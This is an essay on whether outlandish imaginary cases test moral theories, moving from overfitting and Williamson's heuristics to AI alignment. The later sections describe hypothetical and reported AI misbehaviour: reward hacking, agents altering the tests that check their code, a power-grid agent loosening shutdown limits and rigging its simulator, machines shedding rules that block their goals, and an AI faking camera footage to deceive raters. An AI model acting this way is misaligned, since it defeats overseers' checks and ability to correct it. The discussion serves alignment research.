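A case might be poor evidence against a moral theory even if everyone gave the same answer to it, whatever order they heard the cases in. It might describe a world so unlike ours that what the theory implies there doesn't matter. Or the answer might be wrong, and consistent only because everyone makes the same mistake.

In *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011), the philosopher Jakob Elster asked whether stories about ray guns and non-existent creatures can test moral principles. He considered two reasons to think they can't. The first, which is close to Machery's objection, is that we can't rely on our reactions to things so far from our experience. The second is that moral principles are meant to guide action in this world, so their implications for other worlds don't matter.

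### Standards and guides

Whether other worlds matter depends on the kind of principle being tested. A standard of rightness states what makes an act right, while a decision guide is a rule for choosing what to do. A person can hold both. In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers describes a utilitarian who thinks the right act is whichever one actually turns out best, but chooses the act she expects to turn out best because she can't see the future.

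A climbing club might tell its members to turn back at two o'clock, wherever they are. Nobody would object that this is bad advice on a planet where the sun never sets. The members will all be climbing on Earth, so the rule is a good guide if climbers who follow it come home more often than climbers who don't. But suppose the club claims that carrying on after two is what *makes* a climb reckless. Then the planet is a fair test, and the claim fails it, because the danger makes the climb reckless and the hour is only a sign of danger.

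Utilitarians usually offer their principle as a standard, so Nozick's utility monster is a fair test of it. If utilitarians restricted the standard to creatures like us, the monster would no longer refute it. But if producing the most happiness is right only when there are no utility monsters, then some fact about human beings helps explain why it is right, and the standard ought to include that fact.

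Stoner and Swartwood (2017), in *Fanciful Examples*, think much of the hostility to strange cases comes from using them as guides to action. They discuss the ticking bomb, a story in which torturing a prisoner is certain to save thousands of lives. Many people judge the torture permissible, but real plots are rarely like that, suspects are hard to identify, and torture doesn't produce reliable testimony. Henry Shue, who had argued in 1978 that artificial cases make bad ethics, later narrowed his slogan to "do not base any institutional preparations on imaginary cases". Stoner and Swartwood accept the narrower version. The story counts against the principle that torture is always wrong, but an interrogator can't use it to decide what to do.

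The same limit applies to realistic fiction. In *Les Misérables*, Jean Valjean steals bread to feed his sister's children. His case counts against the principle that theft is always wrong, but it would be a mistake to conclude that theft ought to be legal. *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) compares such mistakes to problems of external validity in social science, where a result that holds in an experiment may not hold outside it.

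### Three criteria for a good case

According to Stoner and Swartwood, a case has to meet three criteria to count against a belief, and strangeness is not one of them:

- Most people in the intended audience can form a definite judgement about it.
- They still find that judgement credible after reflection.
- The judgement really conflicts with the belief under test.

In one of their own cases, an extremely strange one, a seven-footed creature with a snout steps out of a spaceship and asks the way to the nearest library, because it wants to understand the background to some episodes of *Ally McBeal* that have reached its planet. Hardly anyone will hesitate to say that you may not kill and eat it to find out whether it tastes good. This judgement also holds up on reflection, since our prejudices are unlikely to favour creatures with snouts. It conflicts directly with the belief that only members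 of our own species matter morally.

A case of Derek Parfit's does much worse, although it involves nothing more exotic than an earthquake. You and your child are trapped in collapsing wreckage with a woman called Black. You could save the child by using Black's body as a shield, which would destroy one of her legs. You could also save yourself, but that would destroy her other leg. You believe that only saving a child could justify such an injury, so you save the child and let yourself die. Parfit was arguing against a principle he took from Susan Wolf, that if we harm people without their consent as a means to some aim, we treat them merely as a means, which makes the act wrong if other things are equal. He expected readers to agree that destroying one leg was wrong, but that you were not treating Black merely as a means, since you gave up your life to spare her other leg. Stoner and Swartwood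 can't form a judgement, because the story is too complicated and leaves out why Black refuses consent.

A case can also produce a quick judgement that doesn't last. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never minds what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. Most readers call him irrational. But when Tuesday comes he minds as much as anyone, and Sharon Street argued that imagining being him is much harder than it looks. Stoner and Swartwood admit that the case's strangeness causes this difficulty, but they add that most Americans today would find it just as hard to imagine having been born into slavery, which happened to millions of people.

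Some critics object that far-fetched cases leave no room for noticing what matters in a situation or finding a way out of it. Anscombe similarly refused to accept that only two courses were open. Stoner and Swartwood reply that a case is meant to show people a conflict among their own beliefs, and that seeing this conflict takes no special wisdom.

They argue convincingly against banning strange cases outright. But most of the difficulty is now in the second criterion, which assumes people can tell by reflection when a judgement deserves belief.

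### Fitting a curve to noisy readings

Suppose each weight you hang on a spring stretches it by 10 mm, and your readings may be wrong by 1 mm either way. You don't know the rule, so you take five readings and look for a formula that fits. You could use the straight line closest to the points, which is 10 times the number of weights plus 0.2, or a curve with powers up to the fourth, which you can adjust to pass exactly through all five. You then hang a sixth weight.

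| Weights | Reading (mm) | Straight line | Fourth-power curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.2 | 10 |
| 2 | 21 | 20.2 | 21 |
| 3 | 29 | 30.2 | 29 |
| 4 | 41 | 40.2 | 41 |
| 5 | 50 | 50.2 | 50 |
| 6 (new) | 61 | 60.2 | 35 |

The line misses all of the first five readings but nearly matches the sixth. The curve fits the first five perfectly, then predicts that a sixth weight will shorten the spring. Adding a fifth-power term makes the curve pass through all six points, but it then predicts 117 mm for a seventh weight, when the true figure is 70 mm.

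Statisticians call this overfitting. The line has two adjustable numbers, or degrees of freedom, while the curve has five, enough to reproduce the errors in the readings as well as the pattern.

Robin Hanson, whose defence of economic efficiency Caplan attacked with his imaginary Nazis, applied the comparison to ethics. In his blog post *Minimal Morality*, he says that a typical paper in moral philosophy proposes a principle to fit the author's intuitions about a narrow range of situations, such as people drowning in a lake. He argues that this makes sense if the intuitions are very reliable, but that the more error we expect in them, the simpler our principles should be. In *Why health is not special*, he adds that this might, but need not, favour a theory as simple as utilitarianism. Nick Beckstead used the same comparison in his 2013 doctoral thesis and concluded that we should assess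 a moral theory by the whole classes of judgements it gets right or wrong, rather than dismiss it because of a few counterexamples.

The comparison doesn't assume that the truth is simple, so it can hold even if morality is complicated, as Ross might object. When readings are few and noisy, a simple formula can predict better than a complicated one even if the real pattern has many twists, because there isn't enough evidence to locate the twists.

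### Williamson on false counterexamples

In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson accuses philosophers in general of overfitting and proposes an explanation of where the errors come from.

A heuristic is a quick rule of thumb that is right often enough to be useful, like sniffing food to find out whether it has gone off. In *Heuristics* (2023), a draft of the book's first chapter, Williamson argues that we rely on many such rules without noticing. If you read that Mary was in London when a man whistled at her, and that she took a step towards him and slapped him, you will assume that she slapped him in London. You have treated one step as too small to matter, which is nearly always correct, although a single step can occasionally take someone out of London. The same rule implies that losing a single hair never makes anyone bald, and therefore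 that a man with no hair isn't bald. We may also be applying the rule to Temkin's series of pains when we ignore the slight drop in intensity at each step.

Nearly everyone uses these rules, so Williamson doesn't expect people to disagree about the results. Thinking harder may not help either, if it only means applying the same rules more carefully. He calls cases that mislead us in this way fool's counterexamples, after fool's gold.

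*Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), a draft of the second chapter, describes two ways philosophers respond to an apparent counterexample. They may treat one widely shared verdict as enough to refute a theory, so a single error can make them discard a true theory for good. Or they may add a condition to exclude the case, then another when someone finds a new case. Williamson's main example is the definition of knowledge. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who have a justified belief that is true only by luck, and most philosophers agreed that these people don't *know*. Philosophers spent decades proposing longer definitions, and each met new counterexamples. Williamson compares this to the epicycles that astronomers added to Ptolemy's system whenever a planet was not where the system predicted. He recommends simpler theories that fit the verdicts less closely, because a mistaken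 judgement will then stand out instead of being built into the theory.

### Weighing reasons

One of Williamson's heuristics applies directly to ethics. We talk of weighing the reasons for and against an act, as if each went into one pan of a scale and the heavier side decided the matter. On this model, two reasons for an act always make a stronger case than either does alone.

Williamson gives a case in which two good reasons for a choice together count against it. Someone draws a number at random from 1 to 12. You win $100 if you correctly guess whether it is even or odd, and lose $100 otherwise. A perfectly reliable informant tells you that the number is 2, 4, 6 or 7. Three of the four are even, so you have a good reason to guess "even". A second informant, equally reliable, tells you that it is 7, 8, 10 or 12, which on its own is just as good a reason to guess "even". The only number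 on both lists is 7, so you should guess "odd".

A defender of weighing reasons can say that each report becomes a reason to guess "odd" once you have the other. Williamson answers that this abandons the comparison with a scale. If adding a second lump of metal can move both lumps to the opposite pan, you need some other method to find out which pan they will end up in, and in this case probability theory alone gave the answer. He allows that weighing usually gives the right answer in realistic cases, and concludes that it is a useful heuristic.

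The same thing can happen when more is at stake than a bet. A judge receives two letters praising a defendant's character, and each is a reason for leniency. Then she notices that the letters are identical, which suggests that the defendant wrote both. Williamson's own practical example is compensation for discrimination. If a court adds what a woman is owed for being black to what she is owed for being a woman, it may seriously undercompensate her, because black women can suffer discrimination that neither black men nor white women face. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made this argument in 1989.

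Kagan had attacked the same additive picture in discussing paired cases, but Williamson's diagnosis extends to judgements about single cases. Ross compared duties to physical forces, and anyone who decides a difficult case by adding up the considerations on each side uses a method that sometimes fails. If her conclusion conflicts with a moral theory, the method may be at fault. This isn't a problem for the case of the crash on the way to lunch, where the reasons don't interact in any odd way. It matters more in cases that combine several unusual features, as the later trolley cases do.

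### Whether the charge protects any simple theory

"Always keep your promises" is about as simple as a principle can be. If its defender could dismiss the judgement about the crash as an outlier, and accuse anyone who adds an exception of overfitting, the charge would protect any theory that was simple enough.

A theory has to fit the evidence fairly well before its simplicity counts for much, as the spring example shows. A horizontal line at 30.2 mm, the average of the first five readings, is simpler than the sloping line, but it would have missed the sixth reading by nearly 31 mm, even more than the curve's 26 mm. A moral rule that requires you to leave a man dying by the road doesn't fit the evidence well enough for its simplicity to count for much.

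Williamson also demands a lot from anyone explaining a counterexample away. Someone who wanted to save the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief would have to name the heuristic responsible, give independent evidence that we use it, show that it produces the verdict on Gettier's cases, and explain why "know" still refers to justified true belief when people don't apply it that way. Williamson thinks nobody has come close. He rejects the definition despite its simplicity, partly because we say that animals and small children know things without asking whether their beliefs are justified.

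A utilitarian who borrows Hare's explanation of the sheriff case could meet most of these demands. The heuristic is "never punish the innocent", people plainly use it, and it implies that the frame-up is wrong. She would have more trouble with the last demand. People almost always call framing an innocent man wrong, so she would have to explain why "wrong" refers to failing to produce the most happiness rather than to something closer to the way they use the word.

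In *Biting Bullets*, Greco reads Williamson's book as a defence of people who follow a simple theory to strange conclusions. He contrasts them with particularists, who think no moral principle is defensible and judge each case separately. A particularist never has to accept an unwelcome verdict, but she can't use a principle to explain her judgements. One of Greco's readers replied that a rigid theory can be as useless as an infinitely flexible one if it posits precise facts that nobody can ever know.

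Greco's 2025 review of *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* prompted further criticism in the comments on *Williamson "the bullet-biter"*, a post in which Brian Leiter asked readers of his philosophy blog for their views. One reader objected that Williamson now treats case judgements as "data" that may be false, though he had earlier held that our evidence consists of what we know, and so of truths. The reader could find no such distinction between data and evidence in the sciences or in everyday life. Another argued that we normally recognise a mistake in speaking because it departs from how competent people speak, whereas Williamson calls a robust pattern in their speech a mistake. A third wished that Greco's review had considered the option of believing no theory, as a geometer might if she doubted one of Euclid's axioms but knew of no other geometry.

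The complaint about robust patterns was mainly about language. It also applies to ethics if our settled judgements partly make up the moral facts, but a moral realist can reply that everyone might be wrong about the sheriff case.

Williamson has since clarified that he doesn't treat complexity as a refutation. In his *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* he writes that overfitting comes in degrees, and that adding a complication "is not automatically a fatal step". Anyone who adds one still has to show that it explains enough to be worth having.

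### What would count as new data

The sixth weight settled the question about the spring, but it is hard to say what would settle one in ethics. Powers observes that a forecaster who predicts clouds can look at the sky, but no such observation can show whether one should turn the trolley. Scientists often hold back some data to test the finished model, but she doubts that ethicists have enough good judgements to set any aside, or a sensible way to choose which. Checking whether the leading theories agree would not help much either, since they agree about easy cases and differ over the ones we want to settle.

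The nearest substitute is probably a fresh set of case judgements. A philosopher could publish her principle, and other people could then collect considered judgements on cases she had never seen. Kamm's principles fit her own judgements closely, and this test would show how often they match her readers' judgements on cases she had no part in devising. There are plenty of cases already, since Powers counts 25 under "trolley problem" in the index of a single book by Kamm, but it would be harder to find new ones on which people's judgements are firm. The test also makes sense for someone who, like Stoner and Swartwood, doesn't think case judgements measure anything outside us. She still wants a theory that agrees with what she would conclude about situations she hasn't yet thought of.

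The judgements of later generations are another candidate. Kant held that we must never treat anyone merely as a means, which seems to rule out a marriage contract that puts the wife under her husband's authority. Hardly anyone around him objected to such contracts, and he defended them by asserting the husband's superiority. Powers describes this assertion as an extra parameter that makes the principle fit the opinions of its time, though she doesn't claim that Kant reasoned this way. The principle alone gives the verdict that most people now accept, but the added parameter makes it go wrong about marriage, women's pay and their place in public life. The example is a good one, but Powers chose it with hindsight. Kant's absolute ban on lying was also simple, and most later readers have not accepted it.

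Fresh judgements can expose a principle fitted to chance errors, but not an error that everyone shares. If the end of your ruler has worn away, all your readings will be too long by the same amount, and a sixth will still fit a line drawn through the first five. Likewise, if a heuristic misleads everyone about a certain kind of case, new judgements about such cases will repeat the mistake, and a theory fitted to it will pass the test. To detect the mistake, we would have to identify the heuristic and show that it also goes wrong on questions whose answers we can check, as Williamson did with the two informants.

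## What happens when a theory is given to a powerful optimiser

We can dismiss a counterexample as unrealistic only if following the rule has little effect on which situations its followers end up in. A planet where the sun never sets does not count against the climbing club's rule of turning back at two o'clock, because the club's members will never climb there, and following the rule will not change that. But a sufficiently powerful machine could turn the world into whatever its rule ranks highest, and the result might be as strange as anything in moral philosophy.

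In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) imagine an unstoppably powerful genie that says it will return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory that anyone states to it. Muehlhauser and Helm call it the Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that follows its orders exactly. It can reshape the world by methods nobody expects, and it recognises only precise specifications, with no common sense to fill the gaps. The genie stands for a future AI system that is extremely good at achieving its goals, whatever they are.

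The two authors, who wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started from counterexamples that philosophers had already found, including the experience machine and the car crash on the way to lunch. They reasoned that if every theory so far has faced cases like these, a genie that enforces one of those theories everywhere will probably produce a universe we don't want.

### Pleasure, suffering, desires and rules

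If you told the genie to maximise pleasure, it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel any, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible. This assumes that new minds count as much as existing people, and that a pleasure is worth as much the billionth time as the first. A hedonist could avoid this outcome by counting only the pleasure of people alive now, but Muehlhauser and Helm have another case against that version. Some neuroscientists think that "hedonic hotspots" in the brain add pleasure to sensations. If designers define pleasure this way, the easiest way to maximise it may be to alter our brains so that lying still on the ground is bliss. This is much like Nozick's machine without the library of experiences, and a committed hedonist can accept it.

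A genie told to minimise human suffering would painlessly kill everyone. This case assumes that the genie has no other goal, and that killing people is easier than making all their lives painless.

If a genie's goal is to satisfy people's desires, it faces the problem that our desires are inconsistent and one person's often conflict with another's. It might be easier for the genie to rewire us all so that we want only to lie on the ground. This would meet the goal only if desires the genie has created count too. Counting only the desires people have now would rule this out, but it would also commit the genie for ever to what we want today. Muehlhauser and Helm favour a procedure for working out what people would want if they knew more.

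Rules can conflict, fail to cover a situation, or forbid every available option, as "never harm a human" does when even doing nothing will hurt someone. Muehlhauser and Helm add a problem that arises only with a powerful machine. If the rules are separate from the machine's goals, they are obstacles to those goals, and the machine may delete them or build another machine without them. If the rules are part of its goals, someone has to define "harm", and defining it as pain in the brain raises the same problem as pleasure did. The argument about separate rules depends on the machine trying to maximise something else. A machine that only followed rules would have no reason to look for loopholes, though it might still do badly in situations the rules didn't cover.

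They also doubted that a machine could safely learn ethics from examples. In a well-known story, the army trained a neural network to spot tanks in photographs of a forest. It seemed to work until someone noticed that the network had learned to recognise shadows, because all the tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one.

Muehlhauser and Helm admit they can't show that every moral theory would fail. They leave rule utilitarianism, Hare's two-level utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and Ross's duties for their readers to test. Ross's list of duties would fail at once, because the genie needs principles that cover every case.

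In a 2013 post for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, John Danaher restated the thought experiment as an argument with three premises. The first is that an entity far more powerful than us, with goals that undermine ours, would probably doom us. The second is that any superintelligent AI is likely to be that powerful, and the third is that it is likely to have such goals. Danaher found the first premise fairly uncontroversial, but noted that some people reject the second because they think we could confine such a system to answering questions. The verdicts on pleasure, suffering, desires and rules support only the third premise.

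### Why a remote case matters more

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected to the principle of minimising suffering by imagining a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. The principle would require the ruler to use it. A defender could reply that the principle might still be a good guide because no ruler had such a weapon, but a capable machine with the goal of minimising suffering would have a reason to build one.

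Hanson replied similarly that Caplan's imaginary Nazis had little relevance to policy analysis. That is reasonable if human officials use economic efficiency to compare two bus routes. But a machine that maximised willingness to pay might create strange customers who would offer enormous sums for something it could easily supply.

Suppose a machine can choose among a million plans and scores each one on some measure of value. The scores are nearly right, except that one plan in every 100,000 is worthless and gets an absurdly high score. Someone who checks 1,000 plans at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. The machine compares all million plans and will choose one of the ten worthless ones, because they outscore everything else.

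A philosopher who hunts for counterexamples is also looking for the cases where a theory goes most badly wrong. If a single conflict turns up only after a long search, it is weaker evidence that the theory is false, because the conflict might come from a mistaken judgement. But the length of the search should give us little reassurance when we are deciding whether to give the theory to a maximiser, which may search for longer.

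### Too many cooks

A proxy objective is a measure that someone optimises in place of what they really value, and that only partly matches it. Suppose a restaurant has 100 staff, *x* cooks and *y* waiters. It needs both, so its real value is *x* × *y*. The owner puts a machine in charge of staffing and tells it to maximise the number of cooks.

| Cooks (*x*) | Waiters (*y*) | Real value (*x* × *y*) |
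|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 30 | 70 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The restaurant starts with 20 cooks, and replacing one waiter with a cook raises its value by 59. Every further replacement helps until there are 50 cooks, so any test in that range would show that the proxy works. A straight line through the first two rows predicts a value of 5,600 for 100 cooks, but the true value is 0 because no waiters are left to serve the food. Choosing a number of cooks at random from 0 to 100 would give an average value of 1,650, which is better than the result of perfectly maximising the proxy.

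Whether the optimiser causes trouble depends on the formula for the real value. If *x* cooks and *y* waiters were worth *x* + *y*, exchanging waiters for cooks would make no difference, and if they were worth 2*x* + *y*, the optimiser would be right to hire only cooks. The trouble arises when both are valuable and neither can easily replace the other.

This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several versions. For example, if you choose basketball players by height alone, the tallest will usually be less good than their height suggests, because height is an imperfect proxy for skill. You can allow for this with ordinary statistics. In another version, called extremal Goodhart, optimising the proxy leads outside the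 range in which it was correlated with the real goal. This is harder to anticipate, because nothing goes wrong until the optimisation has gone far enough.

How bad the results get depends partly on how often the proxy makes very large errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which a score is the real value plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. But if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme real values, the highest-scoring options get worse as their scores rise. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes cases in which hard optimisation remains useful, becomes useless or does harm. Ordinary testing can't easily reveal which case applies, because it rarely includes extreme options.

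### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a paper first presented in 2020, proved a more general result. Their model makes these assumptions:

- People care about several attributes of the world, and more of any of them is better.
- The proxy objective mentions some of these attributes and omits at least one.
- Resources are limited, and pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
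- At least one omitted attribute can fall to a very low level.
- The machine never stops before the proxy is as high as it can be.

Under these conditions, full optimisation eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Even from the highest-scoring state that reaches that level, the machine can raise the proxy score further by giving up a little of the omitted attribute and using the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. The state with the highest possible score must therefore lie below that level.

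Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the total value is the sum of all four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that none of the four can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 3 each and the other two at about 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero.

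The total doesn't fall without limit here because I don't let any attribute fall below zero. The more alarming conclusion therefore depends on the fourth assumption, which is plausible for some attributes and not for others. For example, the number of waiters in a restaurant can't fall below zero, but a community can become much worse than having no community.

### Eckersley's argument against a single ranking

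Eckersley (2019) argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that no machine making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should have a single utility function, even one that includes everything we value. A utility function gives every outcome a number and so ranks each one against every other. The impossibility theorems in population ethics show that any such ranking violates at least one condition that most people find compelling. Learning the function from human choices doesn't help if the result is still a complete ranking. Eckersley also thought it would be irresponsible to abandon one of these conditions when there is so little agreement about which one should go.

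He proposed building uncertainty into the objective. One way is to leave some comparisons open, but at least two must be left open. In the circle of five populations P, Q, R, S and T, suppose you leave out only the comparison between T and P. The other four comparisons still imply that P is better than T, which is the wrong answer.

The other way is to give each comparison a probability. If five comparisons cannot all be right, at least one must have a 20 per cent chance or more of being wrong. Otherwise the five chances of error would add up to less than 100 per cent, leaving some chance that all five were right. For a circle of *n* comparisons, the minimum is 1/*n*. A machine whose objective included these probabilities could act when one option was clearly more likely to be best and ask for human supervision when none was.

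Eckersley conjectured, but did not prove, that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disable or disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of goals. The second claim seems doubtful to me as stated, because uncertainty protects us only if it leads the agent to hold back. An agent that averages over the possible rankings, as Greaves and Ord suggested for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, ends up with a single ranking again.

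### Whether an intelligent machine would be so literal

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, called all such scenarios incoherent. He found it odd to suppose that a machine could be clever enough to be unstoppable and still conclude that benevolence means forcing people into jars where they are happy. He argued that such a machine would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors and its searches stop early, so it would have to take its programmers seriously if they protested that the plan was a mistake. To ignore them, it would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question while knowing that they could be wrong.

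Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already answered a similar objection. He argued that a machine runs its code as written and doesn't reinterpret it to fit what the programmers meant. An added instruction to do what they mean would be more code, which could also go wrong. For example, a machine that maximises its programmers' satisfaction might do so most easily by altering their brains. Loosemore replied that a machine that has to consult its programmers before acting can't start by altering their brains.

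I think Loosemore confuses a difference in goals with a mistake about the facts. The machine in the restaurant may know that the owner wants a balance of cooks and waiters. Its goal is still to have as many cooks as possible, and replacing the last waiter serves that goal. But Loosemore is right that literalness comes from a particular design, with one explicit goal at the top. He preferred systems in which many weak constraints act together, so that no single error decides the outcome. Muehlhauser and Helm say in a note that they mean a future machine with a utility function over states of the world, not the reinforcement learners of their day. Their verdicts therefore rely on an auxiliary assumption about how the machine works, and someone who wants to keep the moral theory can reject that assumption instead.

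Language models have made part of the assumption look dated. GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI, advised a questioner against uploading their mind into a simulation of endless bliss, because it would mean giving up their individuality and connection to the real world. That is close to Nozick's view of the experience machine. The same model gave a bad answer about taking $50 from an old woman's purse. The questioner claimed she would want him to have it if she were a moral person, and GPT-3 answered that taking it was good if she could afford the loss. Still, a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has much more to learn from than a network trained on a few photographs of tanks.

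The standard reply is that someone can understand a value without adopting it. A con man, for example, may understand kindness very well. Training a system to predict what people write can teach it what they value without making it pursue the same things.

One answer is to make the model's understanding the goal. A language model could score each plan by how highly people would rate it, and another system could search for the plan with the highest score. A model that misjudges only one plan in 100,000 would be an excellent moral adviser, but a maximiser searching a million plans would still find the ones the model misjudges.

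### Optimising less

A machine might do better to stop short of the extreme end of a ranking if the danger lies there. In the restaurant, replacing 30 waiters gives the best possible result, but replacing any number up to 59 still improves on the starting point. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a "quantiliser", which chooses at random from the top few per cent of options instead of taking the best. The top 1 per cent of a million plans is 10,000 plans, including the ten worthless ones, so a quantiliser choosing among them has a one in 1,000 chance of picking a worthless plan, whereas a maximiser is certain to pick one. However, the quantiliser will also usually miss the best plans.

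Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two other limits. The first is to hold every attribute that the proxy omits at its present level, so that gains on a suitable proxy are real gains. This is hard without knowing which attributes to protect. The second is to keep changing the proxy. Once the restaurant has more than 50 cooks, the owner could tell the machine to count waiters instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a version of this works if the machine doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and doesn't interfere with their ability to change its goal.

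*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based goal causes a catastrophe, but is useful if its capabilities are limited by the right amount. To make full optimisation safe, the designer would have to convey a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. In the paper's simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose that 1 per cent of outcomes are safe, that only one in a million is attainable, and that the agent must reach a safe outcome at least half the time. By my calculation from the paper's formula, the designer would then have to convey at least 2.3 million bits, roughly the text of a short novel.

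That is easily manageable, but Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far larger. For an agent that maintains a company's software, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes in case some proved unattainable. This calculation assumes that you can't infer anything about how good one outcome is from how good another is. A second version of the theorem groups similar outcomes but still treats the groups as unrelated. People's values are surely more regular than that, and a machine that could learn the regularities might need far less information.

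### Absolute constraints

Another proposal is to forbid a maximiser from doing certain things, however much value they would produce. As a moral theory, an absolute ban faces counterexamples like the crash on the way to lunch. In *Absolutist AI* (2023), the philosopher Mitchell Barrington sets aside whether such theories are true. He argues that if a machine proposes to kill millions of people, it is far more likely that its goals are wrong than that we would want the killing. Suppose the chance that its goals have gone wrong in this way is one in 1,000, and the chance that we would want the killing is one in a billion. The proposal is then a million times more likely to come from a fault than from correct goals. An absolute ban might therefore be a good guide for the machine even if it is false as a standard of rightness.

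Muehlhauser and Helm had warned that a maximiser would treat such a ban as an obstacle. In one of Barrington's designs, the maximiser can act only through a second module, trained to recognise and veto unacceptable risks. The maximiser then gains nothing by proposing acts that the second module will veto, but it could still gain from a harmful act that the module doesn't recognise. Barrington gives the example of a machine that may not kill people and instead makes them so miserable that they kill themselves. We would still have to specify the ban well, though describing the worst acts is probably easier than describing everything we value.

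A ban must also deal with risk. If it covered any chance of killing someone, the machine could not drive to the supermarket, and if it covered only certain death, the machine could gamble with people's lives. Barrington proposes calculating the expected harm and rounding it. If the machine rounds to the nearest tenth of a death, a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person counts as zero. The same chance of killing a billion people counts as 1,000 deaths, so the ban applies.

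Small risks can still add up. A 4 per cent chance of killing someone also rounds to zero, so the machine could take 25 such risks and kill one person on average. Barrington therefore suggests rounding more finely for a machine that has already taken risks.

### How closely present systems resemble maximisers

Today's language models differ from the genie in how developers build them. Developers first train a model to predict text, then often use reinforcement learning to adjust it towards a proxy built from human ratings, AI ratings or automatic checks. Marklund and colleagues say that developers commonly penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which limits how hard it can optimise the proxy. They add that most examples of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its objective, have been benign.

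*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a high proxy reward goes with real quality early in training. Stronger optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs that the evaluator has rarely seen, where superficial features largely determine the score. The model learns to look good to the evaluator without doing what its developers wanted. The restaurant example follows the same pattern. Marklund and colleagues also mention recent reports of agents that altered the tests meant to check their code. They imagine a more serious version, in which an agent running a power grid is rewarded for avoiding outages and passing simulated safety checks. The agent loosens the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that the checks still pass.

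These findings are evidence of extremal Goodhart failures in particular tasks. They don't show that any present system tries to maximise a single measure of value throughout the world, as the genie does. But future systems could become more like the genie, because developers want systems that can do things nobody knows how to do, such as curing cancer. Developers can't train a model to do such things by having it imitate people, so they have to reward results, and every limit on optimisation reduces what the system can achieve.

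Developers can correct an objective once they have seen how it fails, much as philosophers add a condition to a definition after each counterexample. Marklund and colleagues agree that such corrections can usually rule out any particular failure, but they think there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. The more capable the system, the more likely it is to find one that its developers have missed.

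## How alignment proposals can be checked

An alignment proposal sets out a goal, a written list of rules or a process for finding goals, meant to make an AI system act as people would want. You can check one in much the way philosophers test a moral theory.

1. State what the system would pursue, precisely enough to tell which of two outcomes it would prefer.
2. Among all the outcomes the system could reach, look for the one it would prefer most.
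3. Compare that outcome with what you cared about before you heard the proposal.
4. If they conflict, decide which should give way. If it is the proposal, amend it.
5. Search again, because the amended proposal may have a different best outcome.

Suppose a hospital wants a machine to keep its waiting list as short as possible. The easiest way to do that is to stop adding patients. The hospital wants to treat people sooner, so it changes the goal to the shortest average wait for everyone who asks for treatment. The average is now shortest if people with slow, complicated illnesses never manage to ask, perhaps because they can't get through on the telephone. The hospital could tell the machine to count everyone in the district who is ill, but if it counts only people with a diagnosis, it can improve its result by preventing diagnoses.

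### Christiano's search for failure stories

The AI researcher Paul Christiano tests alignment proposals by searching for counterexamples, amending the proposal, and searching again. In 2021 he described his work as alternating between thinking of a way to train a safe AI and trying to tell a plausible story in which that method goes badly wrong. The failure he cares about most is an AI that deliberately deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He also rejects any method that would leave an AI much less useful than its unsafe competitors.

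One of Christiano's examples starts with an AI that learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after any action it might take. People rate the predicted videos, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI looks for the plan whose video would score highest. In his failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan to gain influence in ways they can't notice, then uses that influence to show the cameras a fake scene that looks better than any real future. He thought this would probably happen eventually but was far from certain. Since the story didn't contradict anything he knew, he moved on to another method.

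The next method gives the raters AI assistants that point out consequences the raters have missed. It may fail because the AI has learned things about events off camera that nobody can break into pieces small enough for an assistant to check. Developers who refuse to use that knowledge will fall behind their competitors, but using it brings back the problem of fake videos.

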